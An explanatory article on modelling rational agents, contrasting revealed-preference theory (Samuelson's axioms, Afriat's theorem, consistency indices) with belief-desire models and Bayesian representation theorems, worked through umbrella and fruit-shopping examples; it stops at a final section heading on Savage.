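# Modelling rational agents by their choices or by their beliefs and desires

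## What does it mean to model an agent by its choices or by its beliefs and desires?

A model of a rational agent is a simplified description of how an agent (usually a person, sometimes a firm, an animal or a machine) chooses among its possible actions. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists build such models in two main ways. One starts from what the agent picks and what it could have picked instead, as in revealed-preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson launched in 1938. The other starts from what the agent believes and wants, and treats the choice as the result of both. Its usual mathematical form is Bayesian decision theory, in which probabilities represent beliefs.

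Both approaches use "rational" in a fairly modest sense. The agent's choices must be consistent with each other, or they must make sense given its own beliefs and aims, whatever those are. The agent need not be wise, selfish or well informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners fits the standard theory.

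A simple example shows how the descriptions differ. Anna is about to go for a long walk and has to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

### Anna's choices

An option is something Anna could choose, and a menu is the set of options available to her on one occasion. This morning's menu has two options: take the umbrella, or take nothing. On other mornings there may be a raincoat by the door as well. A choice function is a rule that gives, for each menu, the option or options she picks. Suppose Anna's runs like this:

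- from umbrella and nothing, she picks the umbrella;
- from raincoat and nothing, she picks the raincoat;
- from umbrella and raincoat, she picks the umbrella;
- from all three, she picks the umbrella.

The description covers only what she would pick from each menu. It doesn't include the weather or any wish to stay dry. It usually goes beyond what anyone has observed, because some of these menus may never have come up.

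A preference relation ranks options in pairs. Anna's choices fit a ranking with the umbrella first, the raincoat second and nothing last. Rankings can also include ties, which economists call indifference. Theorists can derive a ranking from choices alone if the choices meet certain conditions, but they disagree over whether it merely summarises what she picks or describes an attitude of hers. A utility function then assigns higher numbers to preferred options: 3 for the umbrella, 2 for the raincoat and 1 for nothing. The numbers 50, 7 and 1 would work equally well, since so far only the order matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this kind of scale to the mineral hardness scale, on which topaz scores 8 and talc scores 1. Topaz scores higher because it scratches talc, but the size of the gap has no meaning.

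On sunny mornings, however, Anna leaves the umbrella at home. She therefore chooses differently from the same menu on different days, and no single choice function over "umbrella" and "nothing" fits her. The modeller can fix this by describing the options more finely, for example as "umbrella on a morning that looks like rain", but the descriptions then have to match what Anna believes about the weather. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends reading preferences as summaries of choice, but accepts that a mere change of belief will look like inconsistency unless the descriptions of the options fit what the agent believes about them.

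### Anna's beliefs and desires

We would ordinarily explain why Anna took the umbrella by saying that she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Philosophers call this everyday way of explaining what people do "folk psychology". On the traditional view, as Thoma describes it, the belief and the desire together cause the action and are also Anna's reasons for it, which she could consult when deciding and cite afterwards to explain herself. Neither is enough alone, since expecting rain would give her no reason to take the umbrella if she enjoyed getting soaked, and wanting to stay dry would give her none if she were sure of sunshine.

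The everyday explanation leaves out how strong the belief and the desire are. Anna might think rain likely, want to stay dry, and still leave the umbrella behind because she hates carrying it. Decision theorists represent both strengths with numbers. They divide the problem into acts (what Anna can do), states (circumstances outside her control that affect the result) and outcomes (what she ends up with). The table uses the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's figures for the umbrella problem, with utilities in brackets.

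| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered (5) | dry but encumbered (5) |
| Leave it | wet (0) | dry and unencumbered (10) |

The probabilities here are subjective: they represent how strongly an agent believes something, on a scale from 0 to 1. Anna's probability for rain is 1 if she is certain it will rain and 0 if she is certain it won't. Her probabilities for the possible states must add up to 1. The utilities now attach to outcomes, and they cover anything that motivates her. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz includes moral principles as well as bodily cravings, and warns against equating utility with wealth or welfare.

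The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, for an act A and states s,

EU(A) = Σ P(s) × U(outcome of A in s),

where P is the subjective probability, U is the utility and Σ means "add up over all the states". (This simple form assumes that Anna's choice has no bearing on the weather.) Taking the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. A rational agent, according to the theory, picks an act with the highest expected utility, so Anna takes the umbrella. "Expected" is a slightly misleading word. If she leaves the umbrella at home she will get an outcome worth 0 or one worth 10, and has no reason to expect one worth 4.

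This calculation needs more than the order of the outcomes. The same encyclopedia entry changes the utilities to 4 for being dry but encumbered, 2 for being wet and 8 for being dry and unencumbered. The ranking stays the same, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so Anna should leave it. The probability of rain had to be above one half for the umbrella to be worth carrying under the original utilities, but it has to be above two thirds under the new ones, and 0.6 falls in between. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore carry information about Anna. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, much as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number or adding the same amount to each never changes which act comes out best.

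The philosopher David Lewis thought all this was very close to the neighbour's explanation. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl but, at first, nothing about his mind, and asks how the physical facts fix what Karl believes, desires and means. One of his constraints, the "Rationalization Principle", requires us to ascribe to Karl beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what his body actually does. If his arm goes up, raising it should have been a good thing to do according to the beliefs and desires we ascribe to him. Lewis hopes to spell out "a good thing to do" as having the highest expected utility among the alternatives.

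Lewis argues that decision theory, leaving aside its frills, only systematically works out what follows from some "well-chosen platitudes" about how people's beliefs and wants affect their choices, so using it does not add a specialist theory to everyday concepts. According to these platitudes, people act to get what they want, given what they believe, and they take more trouble over what they think is likely and care about a good deal. On this view, the table above is the neighbour's explanation with its quantities filled in.

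### Anna's policy

Most mornings Anna looks at a forecast before she decides whether to take an umbrella. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history of observations. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in the AI textbook chapter *Sequential Decisions*, work through this version of the umbrella problem with their own numbers. The probability of rain is 0.3. On dry days the forecast is sunny 70% of the time, cloudy 20% and rainy 10%. On wet days it is sunny 15% of the time, cloudy 25% and rainy 60%. Going without an umbrella is worth 100 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, and carrying one is worth 20 if it stays dry and 70 if it rains.

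An agent choosing between two actions for each of three forecasts has eight possible policies. On these figures, always taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 35 and never taking it has 70. The best policy is to take it only when the forecast is rainy, which has an expected utility of 77. This is because the umbrella is worth carrying only when the probability of rain is above about 0.53. A rainy forecast raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.72, while a cloudy one raises it only to about 0.35.

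The policy has three rules: if it is sunny, leave the umbrella; if cloudy, leave it; if rainy, take it. Poole and Mackworth used probabilities and utilities to find these rules, but the rules contain neither, and an observer could work them out by watching Anna leave home for a few months. In that respect a policy resembles a choice function. But its input is what Anna has observed rather than which options are available, so the problem about sunny mornings does not arise.

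Policies get large quickly. Even if Anna notices nothing but the forecasts, by her second morning she has seen one of nine possible pairs, and a complete policy needs an entry for each. In another of Poole and Mackworth's examples, an agent hears whether people are leaving a building, decides whether to check for smoke, and then decides whether to call the fire department. Those two yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 policies.

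### Evidence, meaning and explanation

People who argue over whether choices or mental states are the proper "foundation" for a model often run together questions that have separate answers.

The first question is which observations count as evidence for or against a model of Anna. Perhaps only her choices do, or perhaps also what she says, how long she hesitates at the door, or what a brain scan shows. The second is what "Anna prefers the umbrella" means in the model. It could be a statement about what she does or would pick, or about a state of her mind. The third is how to explain her choice, that is, what made her take the umbrella.

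Dietrich and List (2016) argue in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that the kind of evidence we have for a theory doesn't settle what the theory is about. They compare economics with archaeology, where the evidence is pots, pans and other broken objects, but the theories are about how people lived.

Anna's case works the same way. Suppose the neighbour never speaks to her, but for a year he notes each morning's forecast and whether she has her umbrella. His evidence about Anna consists of her choices and the circumstances in which she made them. He can still hold, without contradicting himself, that she carries an umbrella when rain is forecast because she believes the forecast and wants to stay dry. So "choices" can answer the evidence question while "beliefs and desires" answers the explanation question. Dietrich and List observe that the phrase "revealed preference" even suggests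 this combination, since on its face it describes behaviour as evidence of something else.

Other combinations are possible. A market researcher might ask Anna which of three raincoats she would buy, accepting her words as evidence, but use "prefers" to mean only "would buy". Still, the answer to one question can constrain the answers to others. Someone who uses "preference" only as a name for a pattern of choices has to find the cause of that pattern in something else.

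Lewis's discussion of Karl is about what it means to have beliefs and desires. Lewis asks what makes it the case that Karl believes something, and explicitly not how anyone could find out what Karl believes. The all-knowing interpreter is a way of dramatising that question. Lewis answers that a set of states counts as a person's beliefs and desires if it more or less conforms to the common-sense principles that connect such states with each other, with behaviour and with what the person perceives. Someone could accept this answer without knowing anything about what Karl believes or wants.

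### Predicting, explaining and advising

How much the difference between these two kinds of model matters depends on what the model is for. A model used only to predict choices just has to get the choices right. For example, a shop next to a railway station needs to know how many umbrellas to stock. A table of past sales against weather forecasts may be enough for that, and the manager doesn't need to know what customers believe or want.

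Explaining an agent's choices takes more than describing them correctly. Dietrich and List borrow a distinction from the decision theorist Peter Wakker between models that describe the phenomena correctly and models whose inner workings also match the processes that produce the phenomena. Suppose Anna takes her umbrella when rain is forecast because she trusts the forecast, while her brother Ben takes his out of habit whenever a raindrop appears on his phone, and their records of choices are identical. Then the forecasting service breaks down and both of them hear about it. Anna starts looking out of the window, but Ben goes on as before. A model that fitted both records equally well will now be wrong about one of them. Explanations are useful partly because they yield predictions for situations nobody has observed yet, which is one of Dietrich and List's reasons for thinking that rival explanations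 really differ.

Anna's choices could closely fit the expected-utility table without her doing any calculation at the front door. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* stresses that the rule to maximise expected utility specifies which act a rational agent chooses, but not how the agent arrives at it. A musician who tried to compute the expected utility of each possible next note would ruin the performance. Most people brush their teeth in the morning out of habit, and habit may well lead them to the best act with less effort than deliberation would.

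A model can also be used to give advice, and philosophers call a theory that does this normative. Suppose Anna has the beliefs and utilities in the table and leaves the umbrella at home anyway. Anyone who used the model to predict her behaviour was wrong, but someone who used it to advise her can reply that she made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that expected utility theory makes faulty predictions in many real-life situations, but that this does not settle whether people should follow it.

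Good advice can also turn out badly. Schwarz gives the case of a doctor who recommends a smallpox vaccination for a child during an outbreak, knowing that about one child in a million dies from it, and the child dies. The recommendation was wrong in one sense, but it was right given what the doctor knew. Decision theorists use the second sense when they ask what an agent should do. They take Anna's beliefs and aims as given and work out what would serve those aims best. Whether the beliefs and aims are reasonable is a separate question. To give this kind of advice, they need her probabilities and utilities. From a list of her past choices, Anna could learn what she usually does, and perhaps that she has been inconsistent, but not what she should do about the possible rain.

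## How can preferences be recovered from choices alone?

Revealed-preference theory is a method for inferring an agent's preferences from what she chose and what else she could have chosen. Most of it concerns shoppers, because prices and budgets make it unusually clear what else they could have bought. If a shopper spends 10 on a basket of food, she could also have bought any basket that cost 10 or less that day.

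### Samuelson's weak axiom

Economists in the 1930s explained purchases by saying that buyers maximise utility. "Utility" had once meant roughly the psychological satisfaction a person gets from a good, but economists had gradually stopped claiming that they could measure it. Samuelson argued in 1938 that, without the psychology, the explanation was circular, because economists could tell what had the most utility for people only by looking at what they bought. He proposed to drop the concept and derive the theory of demand from assumptions about purchases.

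Samuelson's central assumption is now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys basket x when basket y cost no more, economists say she has revealed a preference for x over y. Under the axiom, she cannot reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion. So if she ever buys y, x must be too expensive for her that day.

Suppose a shopper spends 10 a week on apples and pears, which her greengrocer sells loose. In the first week apples cost 1 a kilo and pears cost 2, and she buys 2 kilos of apples and 4 kilos of pears, written (2, 4). In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys (4, 2).

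| Basket | Cost in week 1, at prices (1, 2) | Cost in week 2, at prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| (4, 2) | 8 | 10 (bought) |

In the first week she bought (2, 4), though she could have bought (4, 2) and spent 2 less. In the second week she bought (4, 2), though she could have bought (2, 4) and spent 2 less. The two purchases reveal conflicting preferences. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no ranking of baskets is consistent with both purchases.

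Now suppose that she buys (4, 3) in the first week and (3, 4) in the second. Each basket costs 10 in the week she buys it and 11 in the other week, so in neither week could she have afforded the other one. Her choices no longer conflict, but we can't tell from them which basket she prefers.

### Cycles of three or more

The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time. When there are only two goods this is enough to catch every inconsistency, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah note in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a survey of the field. With three goods, a shopper can obey the weak axiom in every pair of weeks and still go round in a circle. Here is someone who spends 10 a week on rice, lentils and oats:

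| Week | Price of rice | Price of lentils | Price of oats | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 kilos of rice |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 kilos of lentils |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 kilos of oats |

In week 1 the lentils would have cost her only 5, so she reveals a preference for the rice over the lentils. The oats would have cost 15, so that week gives no comparison between rice and oats. By the same reasoning, week 2 reveals a preference for the lentils over the oats, and week 3 for the oats over the rice. No two weeks conflict, because each pair of baskets is compared only once. But no utility function can fit all three weeks, since the rice would need a higher number than the lentils, the lentils than the oats, and the oats than the rice.

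Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap in 1950 with the strong axiom of revealed preference, which rules out cycles of any length. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*) explain that Houthakker also showed this to be the strongest test of whether a consumer's choices are consistent with maximising utility. A consumer who passes it behaves as a utility maximiser would, so no further test is needed.

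This result is slightly awkward for Samuelson's original project. He wanted to do without utility, but the shoppers his approach counts as consistent are the ones utility theory already described. By 1950 Samuelson accepted that the weak axiom was almost but not quite enough to establish the equivalence of the two theories, and he treated that equivalence as a vindication. One could equally say that he had restated the old theory instead of replacing it. The restatement was still useful, because the strong axiom specifies exactly which purchases would disprove "she maximises utility", a claim that sounds impossible to check.

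### Choosing from finite menus

Shoppers only face the menus that prices create. The economists Kenneth Arrow (in 1959) and Amartya Sen (in 1971) studied a more abstract case, with finitely many options, where we know what the agent would pick from every possible menu. These picks make up the choice function from Anna's example, with her umbrella and raincoat. If she picks more than one option from a menu, she would be content with any of them.

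Contraction consistency, which Sen labelled α, requires that if Anna picks an option from a large menu, she also picks it from any smaller menu that still contains it. If she picks the umbrella when she could have an umbrella, a raincoat or nothing, she must also pick it when only the umbrella and the raincoat are available. Formally, if c(B) is the set of options she picks from menu B, and menu A is part of B, then every member of c(B) that is in A must also be in c(A).

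If Anna always picks exactly one option, contraction consistency is enough to give a complete ranking. Suppose her choices from pairs went in a circle: the umbrella over the raincoat, the raincoat over nothing, and nothing over the umbrella. Whichever option she picked from the menu of all three, she would reject it in one of the pairs, which breaks contraction consistency. So her choices can't go in a circle. The choices of the rice, lentils and oats shopper could, because her budget never let her choose among all three baskets in the same week.

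Ties make things more complicated, and they call for a condition about menus that grow. Sen used two of these expansion conditions:

- γ: if Anna picks an option from each of two menus, she also picks it from the two menus combined.
- β: if Anna picks both x and y from a small menu, then from any larger menu she picks both of them or neither.

Sen proved that choices satisfy both α and γ exactly when some pairwise ranking explains them, meaning that the agent picks the options that nothing else on the menu beats. Indifference in such a ranking may not carry over from one pair to the next. Suppose Anna likes sweet tea but can't taste a difference of one gram, and is offered cups with 10, 11 and 12 grams of sugar. She is indifferent between 10 and 11, and between 11 and 12, but she prefers 12 to 10, so we can't give the cups numbers that match her preferences. From all three cups she picks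 11 or 12. Her choices satisfy α and γ but break β, because she would pick either 10 or 11 if those were the only cups, but adding 12 rules out 10 and not 11.

Requiring α and β together removes such cases. The agent then has a preference relation that is complete (it compares every pair) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). With finitely many options, a utility function follows immediately. *The Satisfiability Problem for Boolean Set Theory with a Choice Correspondence* (2017) points out that α and β together amount to a version of the weak axiom for menus, which is therefore rather strong despite its name. An agent who breaks these conditions has not necessarily made a mistake, since people sometimes have good reasons for letting the menu affect their choice.

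These results are clean, but they require a lot of information. Ten options give 1,013 menus with at least two options each, and nobody has observed a person choosing from all of them.

### Afriat's theorem

Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the economist knows what the shopper would buy at every possible combination of prices and income. An actual economist has only a list of perhaps twenty or a hundred purchases. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed what an economist can infer about the shopper's preferences from such a list.

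His condition, which economists now call the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, is slightly weaker than the strong axiom. It forbids a cycle of revealed preferences only if at least one of them is strict, meaning that the basket the shopper rejected was cheaper than the one she bought. Suppose apples and pears both cost 1, and a shopper with 7 to spend buys 4 apples and 3 pears one week, then 3 apples and 4 pears the next. Her choices violate the strong axiom but not GARP, since she may like both baskets equally.

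The theorem also needs an assumption called local non-satiation, which says that for any basket, the shopper would prefer some slightly different basket. In practice, the shopper has a use for any money left over. Without some assumption about what shoppers want, as Dziewulski and colleagues observe, utility theory would be compatible with any purchases, because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything.

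Let x^t be the basket she bought in week t and p^t that week's prices, and write p^t · x for the cost of basket x at those prices. Afriat's theorem states that the following are equivalent:

1. Some locally non-satiated utility function fits the data. In other words, in every week the basket she bought has at least as much utility as any other basket she could have afforded.
2. The data satisfy GARP.
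3. There is a number u^t and a positive number λ^t for each week such that, for every pair of weeks s and t, u^s ≤ u^t + λ^t × p^t · (x^s − x^t).
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the data.

In the third statement's inequalities, Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret u^t as the utility of the basket she bought in week t, and λ^t as the extra utility she would have got from a little more money that week. The expression p^t · (x^s − x^t) is how much more the basket from week s would have cost at week t's prices. Each inequality means that the week s basket can be better by no more than that extra money would have been worth to her. If the week s basket was cheaper at those prices, the extra cost is negative, so that basket has to be worse. The limit comes from concavity, which means roughly that additional goods bring diminishing returns.

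The shopper bought (2, 4) in the first week and (4, 2) in the second. Each week the other basket would have cost 2 less, so we need u² ≤ u¹ − 2λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² − 2λ² (the superscripts mark weeks, not powers). Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ¹ + λ²). This is impossible when both λs are positive, so no utility function can be recovered from these choices.

For the shopper who bought (4, 3) and then (3, 4), the other basket would have cost 1 more each week, so the inequalities are u² ≤ u¹ + λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² + λ². Many numbers satisfy them, such as 10 for both utilities and 1 for both λs.

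Afriat's method then turns these numbers into a utility function for every possible basket, including ones she has never bought. For each week, take u^t + λ^t × p^t · (x − x^t), which is the most that basket x could be worth judging by that week alone. The utility of x is the smallest of these figures. Here, for a basket with a kilos of apples and b kilos of pears, the calculation comes out as

U(a, b) = the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b.

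Both baskets she bought have a utility of 10. In the first week she could only afford baskets for which a + 2b was at most 10, so none had a utility above 10. The same holds for 2a + b in the second week. She therefore did as well as she could both times. The basket (2, 4), which she could also have bought in the first week, has a utility of only 8.

The same reasoning works for a list of any length, once we have numbers that satisfy the inequalities. The hard part of the proof is getting those numbers from GARP. Dziewulski and colleagues sort the baskets into levels by revealed ranking, then work down from the top, using the numbers already assigned to set each week's two numbers. Baskets on the same level get the same utility, so the inequalities fail if, in the week she bought one of them, another was strictly cheaper. GARP rules this out, because the two baskets would then belong to a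 cycle containing a strict preference. A computer can quickly test whether the inequalities have a solution, because they are linear.

This utility function is one of many that fit the data. Setting the utilities to 11 and 10 instead, with both λs still at 1, gives a function that also fits both weeks but ranks (4, 3) above (3, 4). Swapping the 11 and the 10 reverses that ranking. More generally, *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) notes that if no chain of purchases ranks one basket at least as high as a second, some preference relation that fits the data ranks the second strictly higher. As with the numbers for Anna's umbrella and raincoat, only the order of the utilities carries information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), which applies Afriat's theorem to working out an agent's aims from its behaviour, makes the same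 point.

The first and fourth statements of Afriat's theorem are equivalent, so any finite list of purchases at ordinary prices that fits a locally non-satiated utility function also fits a concave one. If an economist builds a utility function by Afriat's method and finds diminishing returns, they come from the method and aren't evidence about the shopper.

The data do support a prediction. Suppose that in a third week apples and pears both cost 1, and the shopper has 7 to spend and spends it all. She can afford (4, 3) and (3, 4). If she bought (5, 2), she would reveal a preference for it over (4, 3). But (5, 2) would have cost only 9 in the first week, when she spent 10 on (4, 3), so this would break GARP. The same goes for any basket with more than 4 kilos of apples, and the second week rules out any with fewer than 3. So we can predict, without identifying her utility function, that she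 will buy between 3 and 4 kilos of apples if she stays consistent. Without the first two purchases, we could say only that she would buy between 0 and 7.

### How inconsistent is inconsistent?

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and records of actual purchases often fail it. A shopper who overspends by a penny fails just as a chaotic one does. In the early 1970s, Afriat suggested a way to measure the size of the failure, which economists now call the Afriat efficiency index or the critical cost-efficiency index.

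The index ignores small savings. A purchase counts as revealing a preference over another basket only if that basket would have cost at most e times what the consumer spent, where e is a number between 0 and 1. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) explains that setting e to 0.95 is like treating the consumer as if she had thrown away 5% of her budget. As e falls, fewer comparisons count and GARP becomes easier to satisfy. The index is the highest e at which the data satisfy GARP (or, strictly, the limit of the values at which they do).

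For the shopper who bought (2, 4) and (4, 2), the rejected basket cost 8 from a budget of 10 each time. If e is above 0.8, both strict preferences still count, and they conflict. At exactly 0.8, neither rejected basket costs strictly less than the reduced budget, so the conflict disappears and her index is 0.8. The shopper who bought (4, 3) and (3, 4) has an index of 1.

A common reading of the index treats its shortfall from 1 as wasted money, so the first shopper's 0.8 means that she wasted up to a fifth of her spending. This reading assumes that she has a stable utility function and pursues it inefficiently, which we can't establish from the data. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends this cost interpretation but also mentions a more psychological one, on which the index reflects a shopper's inability to tell similar baskets apart, as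 with Anna and her cups of tea.

Other indices can rank shoppers' consistency differently. Houtman and Maks proposed one in 1985, the largest share of the observations that are consistent with each other. Each week, the shopper who bought rice, lentils and oats could have had a basket she rejected for half of what she spent, so her Afriat index is 0.5, below the fruit shopper's 0.8. But dropping any one of her three weeks leaves the other two consistent, so her Houtman–Maks index is two thirds, while the fruit shopper's is only a half. The two indices can disagree because Afriat's measures how much money the inconsistency wastes, while Houtman and Maks's measures how much of the record it affects.

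The "money pump" index of Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) instead measures how much money a trader could extract from the shopper by buying and reselling around her cycle, as a share of her spending. The index is 20% for the fruit shopper and 50% for the other.

### When passing the test means something

A shopper may get a perfect score only because the test was easy. If prices stay the same while her income rises each week, and she always spends her whole budget, her choices can't violate GARP, because she couldn't have afforded a later week's basket in an earlier week. Economists therefore consider a test's power, the probability that it would detect someone whose choices aren't consistent.

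To calculate this they need a model of an inconsistent shopper. The usual one, which Stephen Bronars introduced in 1987, is a shopper who spends her whole budget but picks the basket at random, with every affordable split equally likely. In the fruit example we can work out how she would do:

- In the first week she buys anything from 0 to 10 kilos of apples. Her basket would have been strictly cheaper than 10 in the second week only if it contains less than 3⅓ kilos of apples, which has a probability of one third.
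- In the second week, by the same reasoning, her basket would have been strictly cheaper than 10 in the first week with a probability of one third.
- She breaks GARP only if both things happen, which has a probability of one ninth.

The test has a power of about 11%, so a shopper who chooses at random passes it about 89% of the time. Buying (4, 3) and (3, 4) is therefore very weak evidence that a shopper has consistent preferences. Adding the third week, when both prices are 1 and the shopper has 7 to spend, raises the power to about 36%, so nearly two thirds of random shoppers would still pass.

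When economists test many people, they can combine the pass rate and the power into one figure. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe one such measure, predictive success, which is the pass rate minus the share of random shoppers who would pass. If 90% of real people passed the two-week fruit test, its predictive success would be about 0.01. If 70% of real people passed a test that only 20% of random shoppers would pass, its predictive success would be 0.5.

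However, a test's power depends on the alternative behaviour it is measured against. Bronars power assumes a shopper who picks points at random from a budget line, but nobody shops that way. Someone who buys the same basket out of habit every week until the money runs short, or who copies a neighbour, may be much harder to detect than a random shopper, so a high Bronars power doesn't guarantee that the test would detect her.

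### What the method takes for granted

The conflict between (2, 4) and (4, 2) shows that no single fixed ranking can explain both weeks. The shopper might still have been rational throughout, because she might have come to like pears less in between. Revealed-preference tests rely on preferences staying the same across observations, and we can't distinguish a change of taste from an inconsistency using purchases alone. The economist Murray Rothbard rejected the method largely for this reason.

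They also assume that one person makes the choices. If two people share a kitchen and take turns to shop, and one loves pears and the other apples, the household's record may violate GARP even though each of them chose consistently. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that data frequently reject the model of a household as a single agent, and that economists have responded with "collective" models, in which each member has their own utility function.

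The economist also has to know what the shopper's options were, which means knowing the prices she faced and assuming that she knew them too. If she never noticed the cheap apples at the back of the shop, she chose from a smaller menu than the one in the data. Economists also rarely see everything a person buys. To analyse apples and pears alone, they have to assume that the rate at which she would exchange one for the other doesn't depend on how much she has of other goods, such as cheese. This assumption, called weak separability, is questionable if she eats pears with cheese, because having more cheese may make her value pears more relative to apples.

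Sensible choices can break GARP when goods come only in whole units. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys one unit of the first good at a price of 3 when the second costs 2, and later buys one unit of the second at a price of 3 when the first costs 2. These choices break GARP. But if she has 3 to spend each time and only wants as many items as possible, they are sensible, because she can afford just one item and the money she would save by taking the cheaper one would not buy another. Treating her choices as inconsistent assumes that she has some use for the leftover money.

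Finally, the basic theory includes no uncertainty. The shopper gets exactly the basket she pays for, so economists don't need to ask what she believes. They can extend the framework, as *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) does, by treating a basket as a list of what she would receive in each possible state of the world. Her beliefs then matter, as an example from Dziewulski and colleagues shows. Suppose a ticket that pays 1 if a coin lands heads costs 2, and a ticket that pays 1 if it lands tails costs 1. A woman with 2 to spend buys one heads ticket, although she could have bought two tails tickets. Her choice satisfies GARP, since a single purchase can't be inconsistent with itself. But if she thinks the coin is fair, she has chosen badly, because the two tails tickets offer the same chance of winning and twice the prize. An economist can add a condition to GARP that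 catches this, but only by assuming that she considers heads and tails equally likely. If she is 90% sure of heads, the same purchase is reasonable.

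## How does Bayesian decision theory derive beliefs and desires from preferences?

The woman who bought one heads ticket when she could have had two tails tickets may have chosen badly, or she may have been almost sure of heads. We can't tell which from her purchase, because it depended both on how likely she thought heads was and on how much she wanted the prizes. If we knew either her probabilities or her utilities, we could infer something about the other, but we start with neither.

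Bayesian decision theorists avoid this problem by using many more preferences, most of them between gambles. Their representation theorems show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can describe her as maximising expected utility. In the umbrella table, we derived Anna's preference for the umbrella from her probabilities and utilities, whereas the theorems derive probabilities and utilities from preferences. The standard belief-desire model therefore usually rests on preferences too.

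### Ramsey's fair coin

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey developed the first method of this kind in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He wanted to measure how strongly a person believes something. He rejected strength of feeling as a measure because people feel very little about things they take for granted. An older method was to offer a bet. If Anna would pay at most 3 euros for a ticket that pays 10 euros if it rains, we might take her probability for rain to be 0.3. This assumes that each additional euro matters equally to her. To correct for that, we need to know her utilities, but we seem to need her probabilities to measure them.

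Ramsey started with a proposition that the person doesn't care about in itself, which he called "ethically neutral". For Anna, this proposition, N, might be "the next bus has an even number". Suppose the prizes are a ticket to an indoor concert, a book and a bar of chocolate. The method has three steps.

1. Use N as a fair coin. Anna prefers the concert to the chocolate, but she is indifferent between "the concert if N, the chocolate otherwise" and "the chocolate if N, the concert otherwise". If p is her probability for N, and C and H are her utilities for the concert and the chocolate, then pC + (1 − p)H = pH + (1 − p)C. This simplifies to (2p − 1)(C − H) = 0. Since C and H differ, p must be ½, whatever they are.
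2. Scale her utilities. Suppose she is indifferent between the book for certain and "the concert if N, the chocolate otherwise". The book must then lie halfway between the other two. If we set the chocolate at 0 and the concert at 10, the book is worth 5. We can find a prize halfway between the chocolate and the book, worth 2.5, and continue dividing the scale as finely as we like.
3. Read off her other beliefs. Offer her "the concert if it rains, the chocolate otherwise". If she is indifferent between this and the prize worth 2.5, her probability for rain is 0.25.

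In general, if she is indifferent between x for certain and "y if q, z otherwise", her probability for q is

P(q) = (U(x) − U(z)) / (U(y) − U(z)).

The derivation in the first step, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, assumes that Anna maximises expected utility and that her probabilities for N and not-N sum to 1. It also requires a suitable N. If Anna collects sightings of even-numbered buses, N is not neutral and we have to find another proposition. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott describes Ramsey's axioms as somewhat incomplete and offers a new theorem that doesn't need neutral propositions.

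### Lotteries with known probabilities

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern solved a simpler problem, in which the agent knows the probabilities. Their agent chooses between lotteries, each a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. Lotteries can have other lotteries as prizes. For example, a half-and-half mixture of the lotteries f and h gives the agent an equal chance of playing f or h.

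The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book first published in 1954, restates their theorem and its proof. The axioms come to this:

- Completeness and transitivity: the same two conditions as for a ranking of ordinary options, now applied to lotteries.
- Independence: f is at least as good as g exactly when a mixture of f and h is at least as good as a mixture of g and h in the same proportions.
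- Continuity: if she prefers f to g and g to h, then some mixture of f and h is exactly as good as g.

According to the theorem, an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a utility function for outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and the unit of this function are arbitrary.

We can use the continuity axiom to find the numbers. Anna's best outcome in the umbrella problem is to stay dry without carrying anything, and her worst is to get wet. We can set their values at 10 and 0. If she is indifferent between being dry but encumbered for certain and a lottery with a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of the worst, then being dry but encumbered is worth 5, as in the original table. In the alternative version of the table (4 for being dry but encumbered, 2 for wet, 8 for dry and unencumbered), she would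 be indifferent if the lottery gave her a one-in-three chance of the best outcome. Both versions put the outcomes in the same order, so only her choices between lotteries can show which version fits her preferences.

Continuity rules out infinitely bad outcomes. Savage argues that even immediate death, which people often talk about as if it were infinitely bad, isn't so for anyone who would cross the street to greet a friend, since such a person accepts a tiny risk of death for a small pleasure.

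### Savage's states, outcomes and acts

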